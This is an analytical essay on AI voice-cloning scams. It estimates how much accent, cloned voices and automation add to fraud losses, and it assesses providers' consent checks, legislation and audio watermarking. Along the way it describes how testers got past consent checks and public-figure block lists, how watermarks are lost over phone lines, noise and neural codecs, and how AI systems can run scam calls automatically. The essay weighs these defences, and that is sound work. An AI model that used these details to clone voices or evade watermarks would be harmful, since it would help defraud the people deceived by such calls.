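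A relative's voice is much stronger evidence of who is calling than an expected accent is. Suppose a mother thinks that nine in ten callers who claim to be her daughter in trouble are scammers. She expects to recognise her daughter's voice on 95% of the genuine calls, and thinks that only one scammer in 100 could imitate it. Out of 100 such calls, 9.5 would be genuine calls in her daughter's voice and 0.9 would be scams in that voice, so hearing the voice should lower her estimate of the chance of a scam from 90% to 9%. In the earlier example of calls from the tax office, an expected accent lowered that chance only from 50% to 42%.

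The voice is this convincing only because she believes it is hard to copy. If she learns that half of all scammers can clone a voice, she would expect to hear her daughter's voice in 45 of the scam calls, and the chance that the caller is her daughter would fall to 17%, even though the recording is the same. But a frightened parent may respond to the voice before considering whether someone could have faked it.

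The two explanations predict different results for a scam that nobody seems to have tested on a large scale, in which a caller poses as the listener's sister in distress. If the script is the main reason people believe the call, a stranger's voice should succeed almost as often as a clone of the sister's. If listeners identify the caller by voice, the clone should do much better, and most people who hear a stranger should notice and hang up. The script can work without a clone, since scammers told such stories before cloning was possible, sometimes relying on a bad line and a crying caller.

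Testing this would require pairs of siblings who agree to take part. The researchers would clone one sibling's voice and call the other with the distress script, using either the clone or an equally good synthetic voice with the same accent, chosen at random. By the formula used for the Arizona experiment, detecting a rise from 24% to 36% would take about 225 pairs in each group. Half of each group could get the call from a phone number that looks like the sibling's own, to measure how much the matching number adds. The study would be expensive, but without it, any figure for how much a clone adds to a family-emergency scam is a guess.

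My guess is that a cloned voice matters a great deal at the start of the call and much less afterwards. The California kidnapping scam fits this, since the caller used the daughter's voice only briefly. But one successful scam can't show whether the mother would have paid without the recording.

### What an hour of scam calls earns

A scam can also spread because it gets cheaper, even if it doesn't become more persuasive. Heiding and colleagues estimated the hourly profit from scam calls. A human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. AI callers would lose money with Llama, OpenAI or Play.AI voices, and make $1 to $3 an hour with Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs.

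They also estimated that building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. To earn that back, the scammer would have to run the system continuously for 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame. On these figures, AI scam calls only roughly broke even.

The payback times appear to assume that the system makes one call at a time. For ElevenLabs, $16,120 spread over 226 days of 24 hours is about $2.97 an hour, which matches the top of the estimated range. Unlike a human caller, software can make many calls at once, and a system making ten at a time would pay for itself in about 23 days if the scammer could find enough people to call.

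The margins are thin, so modest errors could turn a profit into a loss. If the estimates take their success rates from the survey, they probably overstate what a scammer would earn, because some people who say they might comply won't. But the cost of running voice software may keep falling. The estimate for human callers also depends on US wages. A caller who cost $27 an hour less would break even, which may help explain why human scam callers still operate in countries where pay is low. Automation would save those operations much less.

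ElevenLabs' top rank in estimated profit may also have little to do with its voice. It seems to have been the only system the researchers paired with the sister story, which got the highest compliance of any scam. If the story explains the profit estimate, another system might have earned as much with the same script.

A real clone would also take more work than the one in the survey. Heiding and colleagues could play one "sister" to everyone in the group, but a scammer imitating a real sister needs a recording of her, her sibling's phone number and some reason to think the two are related. Software could do some of the work of finding these for each target. An automated bank scam needs only a list of phone numbers and a voice that sounds like an employee's, so it is easier to repeat a million times, even if far fewer of the people who answer would pay.

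## Estimating what an accent, a clone and automation add to a scam

What a scammer takes from a batch of calls is the product of four numbers:

losses = calls made × share heard × share who comply × average loss

Suppose a scammer makes 100,000 calls and people hear 10% of them. If 1% of those people comply and lose $1,000 each, the scam has 100 victims and takes $100,000.

These are round assumptions, but Tu and colleagues' Arizona experiment gives some idea of how realistic they are. Of the people on their list, 8.5% pressed 1 to continue, so 10% is a reasonable guess at the share who hear a call. Most of the calls reached voicemail, but 112 of the 3,000 people rang back, and a scammer with a working number would get return calls too. Compliance is harder to estimate. The experiment may have tricked 3.7% of the people on the list, while only 0.1% of the calls in the example succeed. The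 example's rate should be lower, because people in the experiment only had to type four digits, while the scam's victims have to send $1,000.

Doubling any factor doubles the total, so what matters is how far a scammer can move each one.

### One change at a time

Each row of the table shows the $100,000 campaign with one change. The ranges for accent and identity are 95% confidence intervals from the Arizona counts.

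| Change | Multiplies losses by | New total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| American instead of Indian accent | 1.5 | $150,000 | $40,000 to $530,000 |
| Payroll office instead of tax office | 13 | $1.3 million | $400,000 to $4.2 million |
| The same, with a matching phone number and voice | 3.5 | $350,000 | $140,000 to $860,000 |
| Clone of a relative's voice | Not measured in the field | Unknown | $110,000 to $360,000, from a survey |
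| Ten times as many calls | 10 | $1 million | $500,000 if people hear only half as large a share |

The estimated effect of accent ranges from a large loss to a fivefold gain because the two calls may have tricked only ten people in total. Investment games suggest a smaller effect. British players invested 7% to 10% more with partners who had the standard accent, and in South Africa a mother-tongue English accent raised offers between Black men by 19.5%. If scam victims responded like those players, the better accent would bring the total to between $107,000 and $120,000.

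With the same phone number and synthetic voice, the gap between identities shrinks to a factor of three and a half, which is still larger than the best guess for accent. A more convincing identity can also shrink the pool of targets. A scammer posing as the tax office can call anyone, whereas Tu's team relied on the university's public phone directory, which they wrote a tool to download, to pose as a payroll office.

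The range for the clone comes from the survey of 4,100 Americans. Its cloned "sister" got about 3.6 times the compliance of the fake Mastercard call, but only 1.1 times that of a human reading a donation script. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the cloned voice, so the true figure could lie outside the range.

Cloning also reduces the number of calls a scammer can make. If a clone tripled compliance but the scammer could find recordings for only a tenth of the targets, the total would fall to $30,000. It would be $162,000 if each victim lost $5,400, as the California mother did, but one case is not enough to estimate the average loss.

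An increase in calls is the easiest change to predict. According to KIRO 7's *Think you can spot a scam?* (2026), the FBI says technology is helping criminals reach more people, in more languages and with more convincing pitches. But ten times the calls would not bring in ten times the money. People may answer less often as scam calls multiply, and phone companies may block the callers, as the Arizona university's telephone office did when the experiment filled its lines.

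Automated calls also cost money. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that holds scam conversations by itself, and estimates that each call would cost an attacker $0.39, 72% of it for speech synthesis by ElevenLabs. On this estimate, an attacker breaks even if each successful call brings in $1.16, which implies that about one call in three succeeds, though the people called in that experiment were paid participants. In the $100,000 campaign, only one call in 1,000 succeeds, so finding each victim would cost up to $390. The real cost would be lower because most calls go unheard and end quickly, and a scammer could cut it further by using a free open-weight voice model.

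The scammer must then collect the money. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of email fraud, warns that its profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into revenue. Collecting the money takes time in phone scams too. A scammer with ten times as many victims would need many more bank accounts to receive their payments, and banks try to find and close such accounts.

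Even with these limits, the number of calls and the caller's story affect the total much more than accent does. If the effects are independent, they multiply, so a scammer who made ten times as many calls with a voice 1.2 times as effective would take $1.2 million. But they may not be independent. An accent that helps a weak story might add little to a strong one, and nobody has tested the two together on a large enough scale to know.

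### Checking the estimate against recorded losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reports cases that its members have confirmed. Both cover 2025.

| Category | Complaints or cases | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
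| US, government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| US, complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| US, government impersonation that mentions AI | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,200 |
| US, distress scams | Not given | Over $5 million | Not given |
| UK, police or bank impersonation | 6,016 | £55.5 million | £9,200 |
| UK, other impersonation | 18,435 | £36.9 million | £2,000 |
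| UK, fake chief executives | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,400 |

These figures suggest that $1,000 is too low an average loss for a bank scam. At the British average of £9,200, the same 100 victims would lose £920,000, so the average loss can matter as much as making ten times as many calls. But people who would send $1,000 may balk at $10,000, so raising the average loss without lowering compliance would exaggerate the total. Unlike the British cases, the American complaints include people who lost nothing.

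A success rate of one call in 1,000 looks too high. At that rate, the 6,016 British cases of police or bank impersonation would have taken about six million calls, or roughly one per resident every eleven years. Most people in Britain would probably say they get such calls more often. Either far fewer calls succeed, or many victims never tell their bank. We can't tell which without a count of scam calls, but an error in the success rate wouldn't change the ratios in the first table.

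The American averages don't clearly show that AI makes impersonation more lucrative per victim. The average loss in government impersonation complaints that mention AI is about 10% higher than in all such complaints. For fake technical support, the average is lower when the complaint mentions AI, at $33,900 compared with $44,700. A few very large losses can shift these averages, particularly with only 260 complaints.

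British losses to police and bank impersonation fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, while voice cloning became much easier. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the latest fall. Synthetic voices may have made some of these scams more effective, but not by enough to outweigh whatever reduced the losses. The figures have no separate AI category, and none of their impersonation categories clearly covers callers posing as relatives.

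### What "mentions AI" includes and leaves out

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions artificial intelligence. The label therefore covers people who thought they had heard an AI voice, whether or not they were right, and Bhatti and colleagues' listeners were often wrong. It may also cover people who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme that used no AI. That is a guess about individual complaints, but complaints involving cryptocurrency account for 74% of the AI-related losses.

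Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%. AARP, the American organisation for older people, correctly describes the total as including cloned voices in "family in distress" calls and deepfakes in investment schemes, but the distress scams account for over $5 million, or about 0.6%. The FBI doesn't make clear whether that figure covers all distress calls or only those with cloned voices. If it covers all of them, the cloned voices' share is even smaller.

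Some cloned-voice calls may be in other categories, because each complaint gets only one crime type. A fake kidnapping, for example, could count as extortion. But losses from all extortion complaints that mention AI total only $2.9 million, so including them would make little difference.

The label also misses victims who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI argues that there are many of them, because total investment losses exceeded $8 billion. Some victims surely didn't notice, but the gap between AI-labelled and total losses would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. The figures also can't show a trend, because 2025 was the first year with an AI label.

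Finally, the records leave out victims who don't report. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives reported scam losses of $15.9 billion and estimates of more than $500 billion a year, about thirty times as much. The larger figure probably covers the whole world, because a foreword to the British report puts consumers' global losses at £430 billion, so under-reporting may explain only part of the gap. Even if distress scams were under-reported thirtyfold, they would have cost Americans about $150 million, less than a fifth of the recorded losses to government impersonation.

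Distress calls can cost a family its savings, but they account for only a small part of recorded national losses, so a safeguard against cloned voices of relatives can't reduce that total much.

### Predictions from the accent research

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to survive a good test.

| Prediction | Confidence | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
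| The caller's claimed identity affects compliance more than accent does, if listeners can follow the accent easily | 90% | A field test with several thousand people per group in which changing the accent mattered more than changing the story |
| An accent that is easy to follow changes how true a statement sounds by less than 5 points out of 100 | 85% | Larger gaps in two independent studies, each with many speakers per accent |
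| In a call from a supposed relative, a clone of that relative's voice adds more than any change of accent | 75% | Equal payments to a clone and to a stranger's voice with the same accent and script |
| A local accent helps a scammer most where listeners use a foreign accent to spot scams | 70% | Equal gains among people who link foreign accents with scams and people who don't |
| A local accent changes payments by less than a fifth, up or down, compared with the national standard accent | 65% | A bigger gap in a field test of a bank scam in a place such as Dundee |
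| A local dialect helps a synthetic voice pass for human, but less so once devices commonly speak it | 60% | People who often hear a device speak the dialect being just as inclined to answer "human" |

The first prediction is the most certain because two very different studies, the Arizona calls and the survey of 4,100 Americans, support it. The fifth is less certain because speakers with local accents are rated as warmer, but those with the standard accent do better in investment games.

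The prediction about foreign accents depends partly on h, the share of people who would otherwise have paid but reject the caller because of the accent. Switching to an accent that puts nobody off would multiply losses by 1 / (1 − h). If h is 5%, the $100,000 campaign would take about $105,000, and if h is 50%, it would take $200,000. The Arizona ratio of 1.5 would mean that the Indian accent put off a third of the people who would have complied.

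The only direct evidence that h was above zero is that two people in the experiment mentioned the accent, and an American voice might not have persuaded them either. For the forecast, h is probably highest where news coverage has led people to expect scammers with a particular accent and the organisation's real staff rarely have it. It should be low for a southern English voice in Dundee. A scammer who already sounds local gains nothing from accent conversion, however large h is.

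### How much a safeguard would save

The same kind of arithmetic works for safeguards:

reduction in losses = a × b × (1 − s)

Here a is the share of losses from cases the safeguard applies to, b is the share of those cases it stops, and s is the share of stopped scammers who succeed by another route. Suppose a safeguard applies to cases that make up 10% of losses and stops 60% of those cases, but 70% of the scammers it stops succeed by another route. The reduction in losses is 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 1.8%. On the $100,000 campaign, that saves $1,800.

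It is better to measure s in money than in people, because a scammer who switches to a method that earns half as much should count as half a success for the safeguard. The formula covers only the safeguard's benefit, so anyone judging it has to weigh that benefit against the trouble the safeguard causes legitimate callers and customers.

A safeguard can remove at most the share *a* of losses. By the recorded American figures, a perfect safeguard against cloned voices of relatives would remove about 0.6% of AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses, if no scammer found another route. In Britain, impersonation of banks, police and other organisations accounts for 16% of the money that people are tricked into sending. A safeguard on synthetic voices would affect all of that only if every impostor used a synthetic voice. If a tenth did, *a* would be 1.6%.

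The hardest number to estimate is s, as British figures show. Between 2021 and 2025, losses to scams that divert a payment meant for someone genuine, including bank impersonation, fell by £145 million, while losses to fake sellers, investments, romances and advance fees rose by £138 million. s would be about 95% if the whole rise came from scammers who had given up on the first kind, but it could be close to zero if the rise came from other criminals or from better ways to advertise fake investments.

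The 2025 figures make complete displacement less likely. From 2024 to 2025 the first group of losses fell by £21 million and the second rose by £113 million, so scammers changing methods can't account for most of the rise unless the new methods bring in far more money. The comparison is also less reliable because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they were defrauded and report it. Since s could be anywhere from zero to 95%, the safeguard in the example could cut losses by as much as 6% or as little as 0.3%.

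## Checking consent before a voice is cloned

Consent checks apply only to clones of real people's voices, like the daughter's in the California kidnapping call. The checks vary a lot between providers, and some providers barely check anything.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | Whom it should stop | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box to declare permission | People unwilling to lie, or unaware that they need permission | A few seconds |
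| Recorded consent statement | People who only have clips of the speaker talking about other things | The speaker must read a set text in a language the provider supports |
| Statement read live and matched to the sample | People who don't have the speaker with them | A working microphone, a quiet room and some wrong refusals |
| Payment or proof of identity | People who fear being traced | Money, privacy, and access for anyone without a card or documents |
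| Blocked list of public figures | People cloning someone on the list | Refusals for licensed work, parody and people who sound like a celebrity |

The first three rows are ordered from weakest to strongest. A checkbox won't stop anyone who intends to commit fraud, but it does record that the user lied. A recorded statement is only useful if software checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the sample. Otherwise a scammer can read the statement in their own voice. A live reading should also show that the speaker is present, particularly if the provider chooses the sentence at that moment.

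Payment and identity checks apply to the customer, so someone with a valid card can still clone a neighbour's voice. These checks mainly help investigators afterwards, and a stolen card undermines even that. A list of blocked voices protects the people on it whatever the customer claims, but a provider can't list everyone whose voice might be cloned.

The stricter checks are hardest on people who can't speak. NBC Miami mentions helping people with disabilities as a legitimate use of cloning. Someone who has lost their voice to illness may want a clone made from old recordings but can't read out a statement. A provider could send such requests to a human reviewer, but this would take longer, and a scammer could try to persuade the reviewer with a made-up story.

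### Six companies in March 2025

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six cheap or free cloning services, using public recordings of one of its employees. Its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of them lacked basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. The table combines accounts of the test from NBC Miami and *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), the organisation's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

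| Company | How the user showed consent | Price of a clone | Needed only a name or email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Box or similar declaration | $5 | No |
| Speechify | Box or similar declaration | Free | Yes |
| PlayHT | Box or similar declaration | Free | Yes |
| Lovo | Box or similar declaration | Free | Yes |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | $1 | No |

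Descript and Resemble AI did more, but neither check was foolproof, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Neither could reliably establish that the audio came from the employee speaking at that moment. Resemble AI's check still had some effect, since the clone that the investigators got past it was not convincing. Consumer Reports counted four of the six safeguards as easy to get round. NBC counted five because it included Resemble AI's.

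Companies with stronger consent checks weren't necessarily better able to trace their customers. Descript had the consent check that NBC thought best, but didn't ask who the customer was. ElevenLabs took payment, which leaves a record that can help identify the customer, but accepted the customer's word about consent.

One success in the test is enough to show that these checks could fail. The test can't show how common weak checks are across the industry, because Consumer Reports deliberately picked six companies with a range of practices. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some of the information came from the companies themselves and that not all of them replied.

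By July 2026 at least one company, Speechify, had added a script for users to read aloud before cloning a voice, while keeping the consent box. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, alleges that the service accepted a recording that didn't match the script. If so, the new step slows honest users a little and stops almost nobody. The complaint is advocacy, but a regulator could repeat the test in an afternoon.

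The students also had Speechify's voices read four scam scripts: a delivery fee, a boss who wants gift cards, a tax debt and a grandchild who needs bail. They report that none triggered a warning. Only the boss and grandchild scams require a particular person's voice, so even a perfect consent check would not have stopped the other two. A filter on the script could catch all four, and Consumer Reports recommends one. The filter would also have to let a bank record a warning about these scams.

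### What the large providers require now

OpenAI lets only approved customers clone a voice from a recording. It also requires a separate recording in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence, in one of 16 languages, that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The system rejects any departure from the wording, and the voice must match the sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* described an earlier cloning model in 2024, when the company had limited that model to a small preview.

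The consent sentence in Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* is the same apart from the company's name, and customers can't substitute their own. Google Cloud has also restricted cloning to customers who request access. In Microsoft's recorded statement, the speaker acknowledges that a particular customer will create and use the voice. Microsoft uses the recording to confirm that the same person is speaking in the training audio. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* allows customers to use the clone only for purposes that Microsoft approved beforehand.

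Naming the customer is an improvement because it shows who has permission. OpenAI's and Google's sentences show only that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. A fixed sentence also gives no evidence of when the speaker said it, which is presumably why Consumer Reports recommends a unique script. But software can easily check a fixed sentence in many languages.

ElevenLabs treats its two kinds of clone differently. For a professional clone, it lets customers clone only their own voice and verifies the voice first. Customers who fail every attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask support staff to look into it, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*. The suggested remedies include unmuting the microphone and recording without background noise, so the check clearly rejects some honest people. The $5 clone in the Consumer Reports test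 was probably the instant kind, which needs far less audio and would suit a scammer better.

ElevenLabs also says it screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. But 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes an older test in which reporters cloned the voice of a politician the policy was meant to cover. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

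xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to ask for less. Its documentation, xAI's *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, lists an audio file as the only thing a customer must supply, and describes no consent recording. Users may still have to declare permission when they sign up. The service is available only in the United States, and not in Illinois, probably because that state's biometric privacy law requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint.

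### What lawmakers have asked for

In March 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out in a petition that no US federal law specifically banned faking someone's voice without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had banned the impersonation of businesses and government officials, but not of ordinary people. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, Consumer Reports calls on the commission to resume work on a rule that would cover individuals.

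Congress has focused on the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal property right over AI replicas of their voice and likeness. *Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* (Lima-Strong, 2025) covers the May 2025 hearing. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2026. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas. In November 2026, the software company Fora Soft said the bill had stalled after an objection on 30 September.

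The bill would help a singer more than a mother who gets a scam call in her daughter's cloned voice. Its takedown process would let people demand that a platform remove a replica of their voice, but a phone call isn't posted anywhere, and the mother may have paid by the time her daughter hears about it. The threat of liability might still push cloning companies to check consent properly.

Some states already have laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which has treated a person's voice as property since July 2024. Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells digital replicas of people, says people can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised clone or who distributes a tool built to make one. A general cloning service could argue in its defence that it built its tool for audiobooks.

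The complaint against Speechify cites the Tennessee law and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington, but relies mainly on consumer protection law. A practice is unfair under the FTC's test if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That test fits cloning well, because a person whose voice is copied may never have heard of the service. The complaint also argues that a useless check is deceptive because it makes customers think the company prevents misuse. This argument seems weaker, since the people who see the check are mostly the ones doing the cloning.

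In December 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Maggie Hassan wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and others to ask about their measures against scams (The Washington Times, 2025). In April 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (Axios, 2026) reports that she asked how they confirm consent, how many users they had flagged, and what share of those they caught before the user generated a voice. ElevenLabs replied that it uses automated and human reviews, and the others did not respond immediately. The letters, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), also describe callers posing as banks and utilities, and a consent check would mostly miss these callers.

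In Britain, the campaign Save Our Voices Now wants people to have a legal right to their own voice and AI developers to have to prove consent. That would give providers a strong reason to keep good records. It wouldn't affect a Dundee voice whose owner had agreed to its use.

### What a consent check would save

*a*, the share of losses that the safeguard applies to, is zero in the Dundee bank call because the scammer can use a stock voice. OpenAI also lets any API customer create a voice from a written description, including its accent, without a consent recording, because the voice copies nobody. OpenAI's rules forbid impersonation, and it is unclear whether the tool can produce a good Dundee accent.

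The FBI's figure of just over $5 million in distress-scam losses is a starting point for estimating how much consent checks on relatives' voices could save. Suppose the checks stopped 80% of these scams, and scammers made up 70% of the lost income by other means. The saving would be $5 million × 0.8 × 0.3, or $1.2 million, about 0.13% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. It would be $3.2 million if scammers made up only 20%, and $200,000 if they made up 95%.

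Famous people are the ones a provider can protect in advance, and blocked lists of their voices may apply to far more money. Brookman mentions someone who reportedly lost $690,000 after watching a fake Elon Musk endorse an investment, about 14% of the recorded distress losses for all of 2025. If a tenth of the investment losses in complaints that mention AI involved cloned voices of famous people, the total would be more than twelve times those distress losses. The one-tenth share is invented, though, and these scams mostly reach people through online adverts rather than phone calls.

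The number that decides most of this is s, the share of the money that scammers recover by another route. There are at least three such routes:

- **Another provider.** If a scammer can leave a strict service and tick a box on a lax one, s is close to 1 for the strict service's check, however good it is. One company's check then protects its reputation more than anyone's savings.
- **An open-weight model.** Nobody can force someone who runs Qwen3-TTS on their own computer to pass a consent check.
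- **No clone at all.** Scammers can still tell the same story in a stranger's voice. If that earned half as much per call as a clone, s would be at least 0.5 even if every cloning model disappeared.

Brookman testified that scammers mostly use commercial tools rather than building their own, which suggests that common rules for all commercial services would stop some of them, at least for a while. But he was describing a time when commercial tools were easy to misuse, so his testimony is weak evidence of what scammers would do if those tools became strict. Thomas Claburn reports in The Register that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, accepts that open-source software complicates matters but thinks it is worth pressing American companies anyway. That seems right, since requiring a recorded statement costs little and even a small reduction in fraud losses may cover it.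 It makes much less sense for one company to spend heavily on perfecting its check while its competitors only ask users to tick a box.

### Testing a check

An auditor needs to know how often a consent check wrongly accepts someone, how often it wrongly refuses someone, and how quickly the provider removes a clone after a complaint.

To measure how often the check wrongly accepts an attempt, the auditor would recruit volunteers who agree to have their voices cloned, and testers would try to clone those voices without the volunteers taking part. If 60 attempts all fail, the true acceptance rate could still be about 5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It would take about 300 failed attempts with no successes to lower that limit to 1%. The auditor should report results separately for attempts that use a different speaker's voice, a recording or synthetic speech, because software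 that is good at matching speakers may be poor at detecting that speech isn't live.

Measuring how often a check wrongly refuses genuine voice owners requires testing it on a varied group of them, including older people, people with speech impairments, people with cheap microphones, and people with accents that are rare in the software's training data. An average across all customers could hide, for example, that the check wrongly refuses a tenth of people from Dundee.

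Making the check stricter or looser lowers one error rate but raises the other, as happens when listeners become warier without getting better at telling voices apart. For example, matching software with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 might screen 10,000 requests, 100 of them from impostors.

| Setting | Genuine owners refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5%, or 495 of 9,900 | 9 of 100 |
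| Lenient | 1%, or 99 of 9,900 | 25 of 100 |

The strict setting stops 16 more impostors but also turns away 396 more honest people. Most of those honest people would get through on a second try, but retries help impostors too. If each try had an independent 9% chance of success, about a quarter of impostors would get through within three tries. Limits on retries, such as ElevenLabs' 24-hour wait, therefore help keep impostors out, and an auditor should test the whole process rather than a single attempt.

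Hassan's question about how many violators a company caught before they generated a voice is useful, but a company can count only the violators it noticed. An auditor could help estimate the rest by making unauthorised attempts. If the company flagged 120 out of 200 of these, its detection rate would be 60%. If it had also flagged 1,000 real violators, the true total would be around 1,700, assuming that real violators are as easy to catch as auditors. They are probably harder, so the estimate would be too low.

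The auditor should measure removal time from when the complaint arrives to when the clone stops producing speech, and should publish the slowest cases as well as the typical one. Removal is easier with some designs than others. xAI's customers use a clone by giving its identifier, which stops working once someone deletes the voice. Google instead gives the customer a string of text that represents the voice and doesn't limit how many strings a customer can create, so removal would mean refusing that string wherever someone uses it. The auditor should also check whether a new account can clone the same voice the next day, and whether a false complaint can take down a voice that someone uses legitimately.

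Even a fast removal process only helps if the complaint reaches the right company. When a mother hears her daughter's cloned voice on the phone, neither of them knows which service made it. Consumer Reports recommends that each company offer a tool to recognise audio from its own products, but the family would need a recording of the call to use it.

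## Watermarking synthetic speech and detecting it on calls

Software that reads a watermark might identify the service that made a cloned voice. Watermarks could also help with the Dundee bank call, because a provider can mark all the speech its software produces, even when the voice copies no one. Other software looks for traces of synthesis in speech that carries no mark. Neither can prevent a payment unless it checks the call while the caller is still talking.

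### How a mark goes in and comes out

Embedding software hides a short string of bits, such as 0101110, in a recording without changing how it sounds to people. Reading software later estimates the bits from a recording. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of these systems. The older ones hide the bits in the least significant digits of the sound samples, in faint echoes or in chosen frequencies.

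Newer systems use neural networks. Meta's AudioSeal has two, trained together. The first makes a very quiet sound, shaped so that the speech masks it, and adds it to the recording. The second labels each short slice of a recording as marked or unmarked. It also reads a 16-bit message, which could identify the provider.

The false alarm rate depends on the threshold for calling a recording marked. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared several watermarks on the same clips. It counted a clip as marked by AudioSeal if AudioSeal's network labelled at least 80% of the clip's slices as marked. In unmarked clips, the network never labelled more than 24% of slices as marked.

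The other method is to check the message. If the software expects a particular string of n bits, it can require at least k of them to match. On unmarked audio each bit is roughly a coin flip, so the chance of a false match is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For a 40-bit message with 35 required matches, P is about 7 in 10 million. A 16-bit message is too short for a threshold that strict. Even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries, or about 15 times in a million calls.

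These calculations assume that unmarked speech behaves like coin flips, and checking the real false-alarm rate takes a lot of audio. AudioSeal and another system, WavMark, raised no false alarms on 46 unmarked clips, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 7.7%. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,688 clips without a false alarm. Perth, a third system, wrongly found a mark in 4.3% of its attempts, all on two of the 46 clips.

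A speech model can also add the mark while it generates the speech, as in *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026). A statistical test gives the probability, p, that unmarked speech would match the mark's pattern at least as closely by chance. Calling speech marked when p is below 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of unmarked speech. For marked speech from one model, p was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so on clean recordings the threshold could be far stricter without missing much marked speech.

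### Whether the mark survives a phone call

In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, ordinary file compression did little harm to AudioSeal's watermark, and the standard model kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression. Traditional phone audio is harder on watermarks because it has only 8,000 samples a second and can't carry sounds above 4,000 Hz. After conversion to that rate and back, the standard model kept 99.9% of its bits, but the streaming version kept 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. The standard model puts most of its mark below about 2,000 Hz, and the streaming version puts most of it between 4,000 and 6,000 Hz. If a provider used the streaming version for live calls, ordinary phone lines could erase its mark.

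Noise is a bigger problem. *LambdaMark* (2026) reports that with noise 20 decibels below the speech, or a hundredth of its power, AudioSeal detected 4% of the marked clips and WavMark detected 1%. Neither flagged an unmarked clip, so the marks were missed without any sign of an error. AudioSeal's standard model seems to have coped with a tenth as much noise in the Kazempourradi benchmark, where it recovered the whole message 98% of the time on average across ten kinds of processing, including white noise 30 decibels below the speech.

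A scammer may play a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker into a phone, which adds the sound of the room. Wen and colleagues found that existing watermarks are especially vulnerable to such physical distortions.

Calls also process speech in ways that simple tests leave out. *RTCFake* (2026) lists noise suppression, echo cancellation, compression and lost packets, and its 600 hours of recordings went through real call platforms. Some newer software compresses speech with neural codecs, which turn it into a short code and generate it again at the other end. The regenerated speech may keep the words and the voice but lose the watermark. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that existing watermarks of the kind added after generation fail under neural codecs and denoisers. One remedy is to include such codecs when training the watermarking system. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*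 (Juvela, 2026) got promising results this way, even on codecs not used in training, but the results depended heavily on which codec was used in training.

All of this can happen without the scammer trying to remove the watermark. Wen and colleagues also simulated people who try to remove it without knowing how it works. None of the nine systems they reproduced withstood all 22 kinds of attack. They add that nobody can patch a watermark once it is in circulation. A scammer with an open-weight model can often skip the step that adds the watermark, which is easier than removing it.

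RTCFake's recordings are for training detectors that don't need a watermark. Sending watermarked speech through the same platforms would give a much better estimate than the separate tests above of how many watermarks survive a call.

### Who would read the mark

Detection software run by the bank could check calls to the bank's call centre, where a fraudster might use a clone of a customer's voice. It can't check a call like the Dundee one, in which a fraudster phones the customer and pretends to be the bank, because the bank isn't on the line.

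The phone company carries the audio of ordinary calls, so it could check every one without asking customers to install anything, though this would mean analysing the speech of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The company couldn't check encrypted calls made through apps.

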